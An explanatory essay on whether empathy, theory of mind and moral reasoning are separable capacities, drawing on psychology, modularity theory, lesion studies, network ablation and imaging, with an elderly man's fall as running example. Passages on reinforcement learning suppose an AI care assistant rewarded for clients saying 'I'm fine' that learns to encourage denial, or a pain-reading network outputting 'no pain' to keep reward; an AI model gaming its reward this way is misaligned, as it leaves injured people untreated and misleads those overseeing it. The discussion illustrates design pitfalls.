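# Whether empathy, theory of mind and moral reasoning can be built as separate modules in altruistic AI

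## The capacities involved in helping someone else

An altruistic AI system would help people for their own sake. Some designs use one component to infer what other people think and feel, another to make their condition matter to the system, and another to work out what would be good for them or right to do. This division comes from psychology and philosophy, where researchers have long distinguished several capacities that people use to understand and care about each other, but still disagree about how many there are and what to call them.

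Suppose a home-care assistant, human or machine, arrives at an elderly man's house and finds that he has fallen. He says he is fine, but his hip hurts badly, and he is hiding the pain because he fears that anyone who learns of it will send him to hospital. His daughter, who lives some distance away, has asked the assistant to tell her if anything like this happens.

Helping him well takes several kinds of work. The assistant has to recognize that he is in pain even though he denies it, and guess why he would deny it. His pain then has to matter to the assistant, or it won't act on what it has seen. It also has to work out what would be good for him. A scan might reveal a fracture that will get worse if neglected, but a week on a ward may itself harm a frail and frightened man. Even if the assistant judges this correctly, it still has to decide how to respond to his refusal of help and what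 to tell his daughter, who wants to know.

An assistant can do one of these jobs badly and the others passably. A very kind assistant may believe the man when he says he isn't hurt, and leave him with a broken hip. Another may realize at once that he is hiding an injury but feel nothing about it, record that the client reports no injury, and drive to the next house. A third may understand him, care about him and rightly conclude that he needs a scan, but still wrong him by having him carried out to an ambulance while he protests.

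### Inferring what someone thinks and feels

Theory of mind is the capacity to infer what another individual believes, wants, intends or feels. The term comes from the primatologists Premack and Woodruff, who studied whether chimpanzees could anticipate what a human actor would do. *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* (Cerniglia, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2019) traces the concept from their work to Wimmer and Perner's test of whether a child understands that two people can think different things about the same situation.

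The assistant needs to infer both feelings and beliefs. The man feels pain and fear, and he believes that a sore hip leads straight to a hospital bed. An assistant who picked up only the feelings would not understand his denial or why he turns down help.

Having a theory of mind does not in itself make someone kind. A torturer can understand exactly what his victim dreads. The psychologist Dan Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) gives the milder example of a chess player or negotiator who imagines an opponent's position in order to defeat them. In an exchange with Batson, the primatologist Frans de Waal cites the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who in de Waal's view understood very well what people wanted but was interested only in exploiting them.

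Knowing that someone is afraid also differs from knowing what the fear is like. In *What is empathy for?*, the philosopher Joel Smith (2015) imagines Anita, who can learn that Betty is afraid because Betty tells her or because she sees it in Betty's face. Smith argues that if Anita has never felt fear or anything like it, she still does not know how Betty feels. He thinks empathy's unique function is to supply this further knowledge. An assistant may be able to do much for the fallen man without it. If the assistant knows that his hip hurts, how badly, and what he believes will happen next, it can start to reason about what to do. This is important if the assistant is a machine, because nobody can say with confidence that it has ever felt anything.

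### Four reactions to another person's suffering

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry distinguishes four emotional reactions that older research tended to confuse: emotional contagion, empathy proper, sympathy and personal distress.

Emotional contagion is catching a feeling from other people without necessarily realising that it came from them. The standard example is a newborn crying when another newborn cries. *Contagious Crying Revisited*, a study of more than 300 infants in Uganda and the United Kingdom, describes an early experiment by Simner in which three-day-olds cried most at the cry of a baby about their own age, and less at white noise, an artificial cry or the cry of an older infant. Later researchers have repeated the finding several times, but its interpretation is less certain. The babies may be sharing distress, or they may simply find that sound unpleasant.

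Affective empathy is having a feeling that matches another person's because they have it. The neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, uses a definition with four conditions, which she and de Vignemont proposed in earlier work. The person is in an emotional state, the state resembles the other's, observing or imagining the other's state caused it, and the person knows that the other is its source. The crying newborn presumably fails the last condition. So does a care assistant who leaves the old man's house feeling low and irritable but thinks the traffic is the cause.

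Empathic concern, which other authors call sympathy or compassion, is a motive directed at the other person's welfare. It need not match what that person feels. A doctor treating an unconscious accident victim can care a great deal about him although he has no pain at that moment for her to share. Batson uses the unconscious victim to make this point against de Waal. Concern and shared feeling can even conflict. *What is Sympathy?* (Malbois, 2022) describes a friend who is about to go wingsuit flying. Empathising with the friend means feeling some of the thrill, while sympathising may well mean worrying.

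Researchers disagree about what counts as empathy. The psychologist Martin Hoffman would include the sadness an adult feels while watching a child play happily, unaware that they are seriously ill, because the sadness suits the child's situation. Under Singer's conditions, this is not empathy because the child is not sad.

Batson and his colleagues tested whether we feel concern for others only because they resemble us, which would make it an indirect form of concern for ourselves. They had undergraduate women read an article about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, a dog or a puppy. Readers rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for her: 4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. These results count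 against the idea that concern rises and falls with resemblance. Batson also reads them as support for his view that concern for strangers extends parental care, but self-reports after one short article are limited evidence for that evolutionary account.

Personal distress is an unpleasant state that is caused by another's suffering and motivates a person to relieve their own discomfort. Unlike concern, it can be ended by getting away from the sufferer as well as by helping. The assistant who cannot bear to watch the man wince could relieve the distress by getting him treated or by finding an excuse to leave. Singer describes how affective empathy can turn into personal distress when another's suffering so overwhelms a person that they lose track of whose suffering it is, and then often want to withdraw.

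Knowing whom an emotion is about does not reliably show whether it is other-oriented. Malbois imagines Sirius, who needs someone to look after the children next weekend and so is afraid that his former partner will get hurt while wingsuit flying. He is afraid entirely for himself. Eloise, on a plane, is afraid of being injured herself, but for her children's sake. Malbois concludes that whether an emotion is other-oriented depends on its focus, the person whose good gives the emotion its point.

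The four reactions tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empathy gives the example of a funeral for a friend's child, where one catches the sadness in the room, imagines what the parents feel, feels sorry for them, and is unhappy about having to be there. A study that measures only whether people feel bad when they see suffering cannot distinguish these reactions.

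### What would be good for him, and what would be right

Wellbeing reasoning is working out what would make a given individual's life or condition better. It draws on theory of mind, but what someone wants can differ from what is good for them. The assistant may know that the man wants to stay in his chair and say no more about it, but it still has to find out whether staying there is good for him. A parent faces the same question when a toddler wants a whole bag of sweets.

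Part of helping someone is separating what a good life consists in from the means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry compares this to the difference between a breakfast and the spoons needed to eat it. Being free of pain is plausibly part of the man's wellbeing, and perhaps so is living in his own house, but a scan is only a means. An assistant who loses track of this distinction may give up the house to get the scan, and philosophers' disagreement about what wellbeing consists in makes that mistake easier.

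Concern gives a helper a reason to do this reasoning but doesn't guarantee that the helper will do it well. Batson cites an experiment by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which helping brought a short-term benefit but, for half the participants, also risked long-term harm to the person in need. In that half, participants who had been led to feel empathic concern helped less. They knew about the risk, and concern apparently made them take it into account. The fallen man's assistant isn't given such information and must work it out.

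Moral reasoning is working out what is permissible, required or fair, including when several people's claims conflict. Its conclusions can differ from what would be best for a person. The encyclopedia's entry on altruism describes a mother who does not advise her adult son because his affairs are his own, even though she thinks he would benefit from her advice and fears he will decide badly. Her restraint has a moral motive, but it would be odd to call it altruistic. Similarly, overriding the man's refusal might be best for him, but that does not show that the assistant may do it. The daughter's request raises a further difficulty because she has her own interest in knowing, and the assistant may have promised her something that the father never agreed to.

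### Terms that authors use differently

"Cognitive empathy" often means only theory of mind. In that sense, someone who infers from a textbook description of depression that a patient feels sad has cognitive empathy, although the word "empathy" suggests something closer to sharing the patient's point of view. "Perspective-taking" is even less precise. Batson distinguishes imagining how another person feels from imagining how one would feel in that person's place. He reports that imagining the other person's feelings has induced empathic concern in experiments, and that imagining oneself in their place can help a person understand an unfamiliar situation or can leave them absorbed in their own reactions. For example, an assistant who has never minded hospitals will conclude that the man should just go if she imagines herself in his place.

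In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) tried to standardize this vocabulary by polling a panel of 45 researchers, 43 of whom signed the result. Eighty-five per cent wanted to replace "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The panel recommended reserving "theory of mind" for something narrower, the use of everyday psychological knowledge to think about minds, though 66 per cent of its members treated the term as an exact synonym of "mentalizing". No definition had unanimous agreement, and the panel expected the old usage to persist.

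Researchers use the terms for these capacities inconsistently. Niazi (2026), in *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, uses "cognitive empathy", "perspective-taking" and "mentalizing" for the same thing. According to *Mentalising and depression*, some authors reserve "mentalising" for feelings and "theory of mind" for beliefs and intentions. Work on machines has the same problem. Zhu and Luo (2023), in *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design*, describe affective empathy as an automatic mimicking of others' emotional states, also known as emotional contagion. This leaves out the awareness of whose feeling it is, which Singer's definition requires. When a paper reports that a system "has cognitive empathy", the reader has to check how it was tested, because the system may only have matched faces to the names of emotions.

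### Altruistic behaviour and altruistic motivation

In its broad sense, "altruism" covers any behaviour that benefits another, whatever the motive. A mother bear who risks her life for her cubs is altruistic in this sense, whether or not she acts for their sake. Altruistic motivation is wanting another's good for its own sake. Batson defines it as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare, so a person who helps only to win praise or to stop feeling bad does not have it.

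A person can act from altruistic and selfish motives at the same time. A driver may slow down near children because she cares about them and because she does not want to go to prison, and her care for them is enough to make her caution altruistic. An altruistic motive can still lead to a bad act if the helper is wrong about what would help.

An observer who sees the assistant phone a doctor cannot tell from that alone whether the assistant cares about the man or about an employer who audits falls. The difference may show later, when the audits stop, or when someone else could help the man better and the assistant would get no credit. Batson's experiments vary the circumstances in roughly this way, ruling out self-interested explanations one by one. He concedes that the procedure has no natural end, because nobody can be sure they have thought of every alternative explanation.

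### How machines learn, and the questions for a builder

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths a little at a time, over many examples, to bring the network's output closer to what its developers want. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

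In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how they turn out. Training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The designer decides what earns reward. If the care assistant is a machine and earns reward whenever a client says that he is fine, training will favour an assistant that accepts the old man's denial, or even encourages it. The designer could instead tie the reward to his actual condition, if there were a way to measure it. That might produce much better behaviour, but it would not show what the trained system is aiming at, just as the telephone call did not show why the assistant made it.

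This raises three questions for anyone who wants to build an altruistic system. Can one capacity work, fail or improve while the others stay much the same? Does altruism need all of them, or could a system do without affective empathy, for example, as the doctor with the unconscious patient seems to? Should a builder separate them? Even if the capacities are separable in people, the man with the sore hip might get better help from an assistant whose builders trained the capacities together.

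## What makes a capacity a separate module

What counts as separate partly determines whether one capacity can fail or improve while the others stay much the same. People call a stereo modular because its owner can change the speakers and keep the amplifier. Many philosophers and psychologists have used "mental module" in a stricter sense, and the capacities of an AI system can be separate in several other ways.

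### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a demanding standard in a 1983 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains in detail. A module in his sense deals with a narrow subject matter, switches on automatically, works fast and produces fairly simple outputs. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. A module also has its own brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The ninth feature, and the most important to Fodor, is informational encapsulation, which means that the module has little access to information held elsewhere in the mind. A system can count as a module without all nine features if it has most of them to an appreciable degree.

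An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and the information it stores, not anything else the person knows. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after you measure them. If people read pain in faces this way, a care worker would still see pain in an actor's grimace even when she knew he was acting.

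Fodor thought that perception and language worked roughly like this but reasoning did not. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other. In his phrase, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could see the connection. People also judge a belief by how well it fits with everything else they think. A system that could consult only its own store of information could not draw on all these other beliefs, so Fodor concluded that the systems that settle what we believe are not modules.

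Moral reasoning seems to have the same features. Whether the assistant may override the fallen man's refusal could depend on whether a stroke has affected his judgement, whether the hospital has an outbreak of norovirus, or whether the daughter who wants news of him has been stealing from him. Nobody could list in advance all the facts that might matter. The answer must also fit the assistant's views about other cases, such as whether a younger man could refuse the same scan. If Fodor is right about belief, moral reasoning is not a module in his sense either. The same is true of much of theory of mind, because working out why the man denies his pain can draw on anything the assistant knows about him. Fodor's argument still allows for encapsulated reactions that feed into moral reasoning, such as a flinch at seeing someone hit.

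### Looser kinds of module

Defenders of massive modularity, such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, think the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that plan and reason. To make this plausible, Carruthers weakens the requirement of encapsulation, so that modules may draw on some outside information but not all of it. Each module still has its own function, can be damaged by injury with little effect on other systems, and has inner workings that the rest of the mind cannot access. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), require only that a module be specialized for a function.

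Carruthers argues that something as complex as a mind could evolve only if its parts could change independently. Critics answer that some traits do not change independently. For example, the development of two lungs depends on the same mechanisms that make the body symmetrical. Carruthers also argues that thinking would take too long if every system could consult all the mind's information. But a system with access to all that information doesn't have to search all of it.

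Fodor also argued that something has to decide which module handles which input, and that this looks like a job for a general-purpose system. When the man says "I'm fine", he may be describing his hip, showing his fear or refusing help, and someone has to notice that all three are possible. The psychologist Clark Barrett suggests that modules could share a workspace in which each picks up only the material that fits it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. That would answer Fodor's objection, but it doesn't show that minds work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds little direct evidence for modules in high-level thought.

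*The Architecture of Complexity* (Herbert Simon, 1962) treats separation as a matter of degree. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts behave almost independently in the short run and depend on each other only in an aggregate way in the long run. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out after several hours, though the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

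Two capacities that seem separate in a short test may still shape each other as they develop. During a single visit, for example, how much an assistant cares about a man may hardly affect how well she reads his face. But over a year, an assistant who cares will probably look more closely and ask more questions, and so get better at reading people.

In engineering, a module has a fixed interface, an agreed form for its inputs and outputs. Engineers can test it alone and replace it without rebuilding the rest of the system. Simon's example of a safe shows how much testing parts separately can help. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so finding the combination by blind trial takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, it takes about five hundred.

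But an interface also limits the information one component can get from another. Suppose the component that reads the man's state passes on only a pain score from 0 to 10. Its builders can easily check the score against what patients report. But the component that decides what to do receives only a 7, with no information about his fear of hospital. Both components may pass their own tests, and the assistant may still have him carried out to the ambulance.

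### Four kinds of separation in machines

Capacities in a machine can have separate weights, training objectives, processes or internal representations. Two capacities have separate weights if they use different connection strengths in a neural network. They have separate training objectives if a different measure of success shapes each, for example if the builder trains one component to predict what people say they feel and another to predict what they judge fair. They have separate processes if they run as different programs that pass messages to each other. They have separate internal representations if a single network represents them in different patterns of activity, for example one for pain and another for fairness, so that someone could alter one pattern without changing the other.

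A system's parts can be separate in one of these ways and not in another. Suppose a builder runs two copies of the same language model, one to infer what a person is feeling and the other to read that answer and decide what to do. The copies run as separate processes but have identical weights. If the model has learned to take "I'm fine" at face value, both copies are likely to make the same mistake, so the second is a poor check on the first.

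Another builder uses two networks with separate weights but trains them together on one reward, given whenever the client says he is fine. The network that reads faces may learn to output "no pain", because the other network then leaves the client alone and he keeps saying he is fine. An engineer would find two separate components, but the output of the one labelled "pain" would have little to do with the client's pain.

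Researchers therefore measure structure and function separately. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) uses one modularity score for the connections between a network's units and another for how their activity varies together. Structure can encourage specialization. In an experiment described in the survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), two sub-networks with only sparse connections between them came to specialize in different sub-tasks. Specialization may also exist when individual neurons seem to mix functions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for functions that can be separated at some other level of description.

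### What brain damage can show

Psychologists have often tested for separate systems by studying what people lose after brain damage. They look especially for a double dissociation, in which one patient does badly at one task and normally at another, while a second patient shows the reverse.

Here are some invented scores from two tasks. In one, people name the feeling in a photographed face. In the other, they read a short story and say who has been unfair to whom.

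| Invented scores (% correct) | Faces | Fairness stories |
|---|---|---|
| Typical healthy adult | 95 | 90 |
| Ann | 93 | 55 |
| Ben | 50 | 88 |
| Cara | 20 | 35 |

Ann's scores alone would not show that her injury had damaged moral reasoning and spared the reading of emotions, because the stories may be harder than the faces. If both tasks need concentration, a moderate loss of it could lower her score on the stories and barely change her score on the faces. Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), cites a similar example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones need not have lost a special system for rare words.

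Ann does better than Ben on faces, and Ben does better than Ann on stories. This makes it much less plausible that they merely lost different amounts of the same resource, because whoever had more of it left should do at least as well as the other on both tasks.

Cara also does better on stories than on faces, but Ann outscores her on both tasks. Although the two patients might look like another double dissociation, damage to one system could explain their scores if face reading withstands mild damage but drops sharply with worse damage, while performance on the stories declines steadily. Davies, following Shallice, therefore thinks researchers should compare the patients' scores on each task, as well as each patient's scores across tasks.

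Even Ann's and Ben's cases do not prove that there is one module for emotions and another for fairness. Davies points out that both tasks might use the same two modules to different degrees. The face task might depend mainly on seeing fine detail, and the story task mainly on remembering who did what. Ben would then have damaged vision and Ann a damaged memory, and neither module would be specific to emotions or fairness. Chater and Ganis (1991) argue that double dissociations can mislead researchers about which modules a system has, even when the system is modular.

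In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut examined an artificial network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning and had no separate components for different kinds of word. Damage in one place mainly impaired abstract words, and damage in another mainly impaired concrete ones. John Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) explains why. The network represented concrete words with more features of meaning, so they relied more on a set of connections that corrected errors in those features. Abstract words relied more on the direct route from spelling to meaning.

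McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced opposite deficits in a single network that learned English past tenses. Undamaged, it learned every verb. When they removed 80 per cent of its connections before training, it got 75 per cent of regular verbs right but only 22 per cent of irregular ones. When they left its connections intact but often hid the regular ending during training, it got 38 per cent of regular verbs right and 97 per cent of irregular ones. They don't claim that this describes any real child. But the result suggests that a system could be poor at reading feelings because its training data rarely showed them, even if no component was missing.

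Bullinaria replies that Plaut's two damage sites contributed differently to the two kinds of word, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call them modules. He also found that misleading double dissociations occur easily in small networks, where one unit can have a large effect, and tend to disappear in larger ones. He could still produce one in a larger network without modules, but only by balancing how regular the items were against how often they appeared in training, and by carefully choosing the amount and type of damage. He concedes that real language may contain a similar balance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

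Davies answers that double dissociations, like other scientific evidence, support whichever theory explains them best, and were never meant to be proofs. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) also expected damage to remain informative about networks without sharp internal boundaries. Even a single dissociation can count against a theory. Chater gives the example of people who can still read familiar words but not made-up ones, a pattern that is hard to reproduce in some network models.

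The strength of a double dissociation as evidence for separate modules seems to depend on how well researchers have ruled out other explanations, including chance. In Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, apparent double dissociations in a single network came from opposite tails of a bell curve of results. Two patients with opposite impairments could also come from opposite tails, especially if researchers mostly write up striking cases. Evidence from many patients, on tasks of similar difficulty, is more convincing.

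### Removing parts of a machine

The equivalent test for a machine is ablation, in which researchers disable part of a system and see what it can no longer do. These researchers have some advantages over neuropsychologists because they can choose exactly what to remove, compare the same system before and after, and repeat the experiment as often as they like.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in six language models on 46 tasks. The researchers disabled the neurons that mattered most for one task and tested the model on each of the others, 2,070 pairs in all. Without the neurons for language tasks, the models made grammatical errors but could largely still reason, while without those for physical reasoning, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is a double dissociation within the same models, and it is less likely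 to be luck because so many tasks were compared. Finer divisions may be less clean. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce different human language disorders in models. The researchers could isolate circuits for distinct functions, but the resulting disorders overlapped heavily.

Ablation can make a component look more specialized than it is. If removing a component makes an assistant worse at recognizing fear and judging fairness, the component may just handle the word "not", which the assistant needs to understand "I'm not hurt" and "I did not agree to that". Researchers can check for this by testing unrelated abilities, such as summarizing a bus timetable, and treating any loss there as evidence against specialization.

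Ablation can also make an important part look useless. Neuropsychologists usually assume that damage removes something from a system without reorganizing the rest. McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that this assumption can fail in language models. When they knocked out an attention layer, a stage at which the model combines information from different words, another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), removed single attention heads, the smaller units that make up such a layer, and found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation in several models. So if a builder disables the component that makes the man's pain matter and the assistant still phones a doctor, that component may still have contributed to the earlier calls.

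The method of removing a component also affects where a function appears to be located, according to earlier work that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews. Researchers may set the component's activity to zero, or replace it with its average or with activity from an unrelated input. The rest of the network may never normally receive a zero, so the resulting disruption may be poor evidence of what the component does.

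Researchers can remove a component after training to test whether the finished system relies on it, or leave it out from the start to test whether a system can learn to manage without it, possibly by another route. An assistant trained without a component for concern might learn to phone the doctor when someone falls because its employer audits falls, and it might phone just as often as one trained with it.

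## Whether people feel with others and read minds by separate systems

In *Two systems for empathy* (2009), Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry studied people with brain damage from strokes, tumours or head injuries to decide between two views. One view is that people understand each other partly by catching each other's feelings, so anyone who stopped catching feelings would also get worse at understanding others. The other is that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, and either can fail alone.

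### Patients with brain damage

The study compared 30 patients with 34 healthy people. Eleven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and eleven had damage outside the frontal lobes.

Everyone filled in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire with four scales. The researchers counted two of them as cognitive empathy, one measuring how readily people adopt others' points of view and the other how far they imagine themselves in fictional situations. They counted the other two, empathic concern and personal distress, as emotional empathy. Participants also matched words to 52 photographs of eyes and answered questions about eight short stories. In the stories, someone moves an object without realizing that the person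 who first placed it is peeking, and the participant says what the mover thinks the other person believes.

The ventromedial patients differed from every other group on both cognitive scales, and the inferior frontal patients differed from every other group on personal distress. Healey and Grossman (2018), in *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking*, note that the ventromedial patients also had trouble with theory of mind and the inferior frontal patients with recognizing emotions. Shamay-Tsoory and her colleagues called this pattern a double dissociation and concluded that there are two systems.

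The evidence is weaker for the emotional system than for the cognitive one. None of the questionnaire's scales measures whether people share what someone else is feeling. The inferior frontal patients differed from all the other groups only on the personal distress scale, which has items such as "being in a tense emotional situation scares me". All eight of these patients were men. They reported less anxiety in tense situations, but they may still have been able to feel with someone who is hurt.

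Patients' self-ratings may also be unreliable, because someone who can no longer take other people's perspectives may not have noticed. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, review evidence that patients with ventromedial damage are poor at evaluating their own mental states, which a questionnaire requires. The stories avoid this problem because they have right answers.

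The same review describes what look like emotional losses after ventromedial damage. Patients show less bodily arousal when they see pictures of people in pain. In one experiment, participants overheard an accomplice of the researchers talk about a personal tragedy, then divided money in a game. Participants without this damage gave more to partners they believed to be suffering, but ventromedial patients did not. A region that the 2009 study linked to understanding others therefore also seems to affect how people respond to them.

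Scheffer and colleagues tested another explanation, that these patients can empathize but don't want to. They had 13 ventromedial patients, 13 patients with other brain damage and 16 healthy people choose 40 times between two decks of cards. If participants chose one deck, they had to focus on the feelings of a refugee child in a photograph. If they chose the other, they had to describe what the child looked like. The researchers had predicted that the ventromedial patients would avoid the feelings deck, but they chose it 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the other patients and 37 per cent for the healthy group. In a second version, participants could imagine another person's reaction to a picture or attend to their own. All three groups tended to avoid imagining the other person's reaction. Both patient groups chose it 33 per cent of the time, and the healthy group 31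 per cent. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and choosing the feelings deck doesn't show what the patients then felt. But reluctance now seems a less likely explanation of their difficulties.

Findings from degenerative diseases are also mixed. Saladino, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population*, cite work in which patients with Huntington's disease had more trouble with affective empathy and patients with frontotemporal dementia had more trouble with cognitive empathy. Healey and Grossman, however, describe patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia as having trouble with both, since they misjudge what others think and feel and therefore fail to share their emotions. If the misjudgement does cause the failure to share emotions, these patients may have lost only one ability.

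### Inferring feelings and inferring beliefs

Some of the disagreement about the ventromedial cortex comes from how researchers use the words "affective" and "cognitive". Cerniglia and colleagues take earlier lesion studies to suggest that the region is necessary for affective empathy but not for cognitive empathy, which sounds like the opposite of the 2009 result. In those earlier studies, patients struggled with tasks such as working out the feeling behind an ironic comment. Such a task can be called affective because it is about a feeling, or cognitive because the patient has to infer that feeling. Either way it is theory of mind, because the patient can answer correctly without sharing the feeling.

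But this does raise the possibility that theory of mind has parts of its own. In *Comparing the neural correlates of affective and cognitive theory of mind*, Bodden, Kübler and colleagues (2013) compared the two kinds using a deliberately simple task. A cartoon face called Yoni appears among four other faces, each next to an object. Participants use the direction of Yoni's gaze and the shape of his mouth to complete a sentence such as "Yoni likes the fruit that … likes" or "Yoni is thinking of the flower that … is thinking of". The affective and cognitive items are almost identical apart from the verb and Yoni's mouth.

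Thirty healthy adults answered liking items and thinking items during functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They got 92.5 per cent of the liking items and 90.3 per cent of the thinking items right, so neither kind was much harder. Both kinds activated some of the same brain regions. Several regions responded more strongly to the liking items, but none responded more strongly to the thinking items. This looks more like one process with something added for feelings than like two separate processes.

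Other experiments have found regions that matter more for inferring beliefs than feelings. Healey and Grossman describe one in which Kalbe and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the upper outer part of the frontal lobe, while healthy men did the Yoni task. The men got worse at the thinking items but not the liking items. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to show the reverse, so the brain seems to infer beliefs and feelings in partly different ways.

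Frontotemporal dementia also affects the two abilities differently to some extent. Torralva and colleagues had patients read about people who accidentally say something tactless. Patients with mild dementia were better than those with moderate dementia at questions about what the speaker had intended, but no better at questions about the listener's hurt feelings. Scores on the intention questions correlated with scores on a card-sorting test of mental flexibility, but scores on the feelings questions did not. Healey and Grossman read this as evidence for two partly separate systems. Patients could also be using one system for both kinds of question, with the intention questions demanding more flexibility, just as Ben's invented scores on faces might have reflected damaged vision. The imaging studies in Healey and Grossman's review support some overlap between the systems. Both kinds of inference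 usually activate the precuneus, towards the back of the brain near the midline, and the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

### Measuring both capacities in the same people

Researchers long studied empathy and theory of mind in separate experiments with different participants. A difference in brain activity between two experiments might come from using pictures in one and written stories in the other. Philipp Kanske, Singer and their colleagues developed the EmpaToM task to measure both abilities at once.

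In each trial, a participant watches a video of up to 15 seconds of someone describing an experience. Some videos are upsetting (such as one about a relative's illness) and others are neutral (such as one about moving into a new flat). The participant rates how good or bad they now feel and how much compassion they feel for the speaker, then answers a multiple-choice question. Some questions are about what the speaker thinks or wants, while others require only reasoning about facts. *Risk factors for internalizing symptoms* uses a version with 48 trials, 12 for each combination of upsetting or neutral video and mental or factual question.

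Comparing upsetting with neutral videos shows which brain regions respond to other people's distress, and comparing mental with factual questions shows which are involved in theory of mind. Singer reports that these comparisons identify two different networks within the same person, and that how strongly people empathize does not correlate significantly with how well they answer the theory-of-mind questions. The full set contains 240 videos and 240 questions, which suggests that these results do not depend on a few peculiar stories. Tholen, Trautwein and colleagues (2020) analysed the set item by item to check for this in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) item analysis of empathy*.

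The lack of a correlation is harder to interpret than the two networks. The theory-of-mind score is the number of right answers, but the empathy score is how bad people say they feel after a sad video. The empathy score will be too low for someone who shares the speaker's sadness but doesn't like to admit it. It could also be too high for someone who is just upset by stories about illness, since by Singer's own definition this may be contagion or personal distress. Two scores measured so differently might not correlate even if the underlying capacities were connected.

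The same doubt applies to *Gender differences in empathy, compassion, and prosocial donations*, which describes three experiments with this task. Men and women differed in empathy and compassion but not in theory of mind. This result would be expected if the capacities can vary independently, but also if men and women have the same feelings and differ in how readily they report them. A difference in how much they donated would be harder to explain that way.

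Questionnaire results differ on how closely the capacities go together. In *Empathy and Mentalizing of Mental Health Nurses* (2025), self-reported empathy and self-reported mentalizing shared 43 per cent of their variance, so how empathic a nurse said she was predicted fairly well how good she said she was at understanding mental states. The capacities may develop together in nurses, or people who think they are good listeners may rate themselves highly on both.

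Self-reports often fail to predict performance, which is a good reason to distrust them here. Bodden and colleagues found no correlation between scores on the Yoni task and either of two empathy questionnaires, including the one used in the 2009 lesion study. However, most participants got more than 90 per cent of the items right, so there was little variation to predict. *Using the validated Reflective Functioning Questionnaire to investigate mentalizing* (2018) reports a similar result in people with eating disorders, whose ratings of their own mentalizing did not correlate with their scores on a theory-of-mind test.

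### What many imaging studies show together

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can find patterns that do not depend on one task. In *Toward a Hierarchical Model of Social Cognition*, Schurz, Radua and colleagues (2020) combined 188 imaging studies, which had 4,207 participants in total. They sorted the studies into 11 kinds of task, six from research on theory of mind and five from research on empathy. In one kind, people read about Sarah, who thinks her shoes are under her dress when her sister has put them under the bed. In another, they watch someone in pain. The researchers made an average map of brain activity for each kind of task, then used a clustering method to group the most similar maps.

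The maps fell into three groups. Tasks in the cognitive group require people to think about something separate from what is in front of them, such as Sarah's false belief. Tasks in the affective group involve witnessing emotions and draw on regions that also represent one's own feelings, movements and bodily sensations. Tasks in the third, intermediate group engage both kinds of process in parallel. The researchers found some overlap unique to the intermediate and cognitive groups and some unique to the intermediate and affective groups, but none unique to the cognitive and affective groups.

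The cognitive and affective groups would presumably have more in common if all social understanding used one system, and there would be less reason to expect an intermediate group if it used two that rarely worked together. TU Dresden (2020), where some of the researchers work, called the combined processes a key new finding and said many social problems seem to require them. Recognizing that a man who says "I'm fine" is in pain and afraid is probably one of these problems.

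The division into three groups is not definitive. By the researchers' measures, eight groups also worked well, as did leaving all 11 maps separate, but two groups did not stand out. The researchers repeated the analysis 5,000 times, each time leaving out one study from each kind of task, and nearly all the tasks landed in the same group more than 90 per cent of the time. They did not check whether journals had tended to publish only the more striking results. Scanners also average over very many neurons, so a region that two tasks share may contain separate circuits for each.

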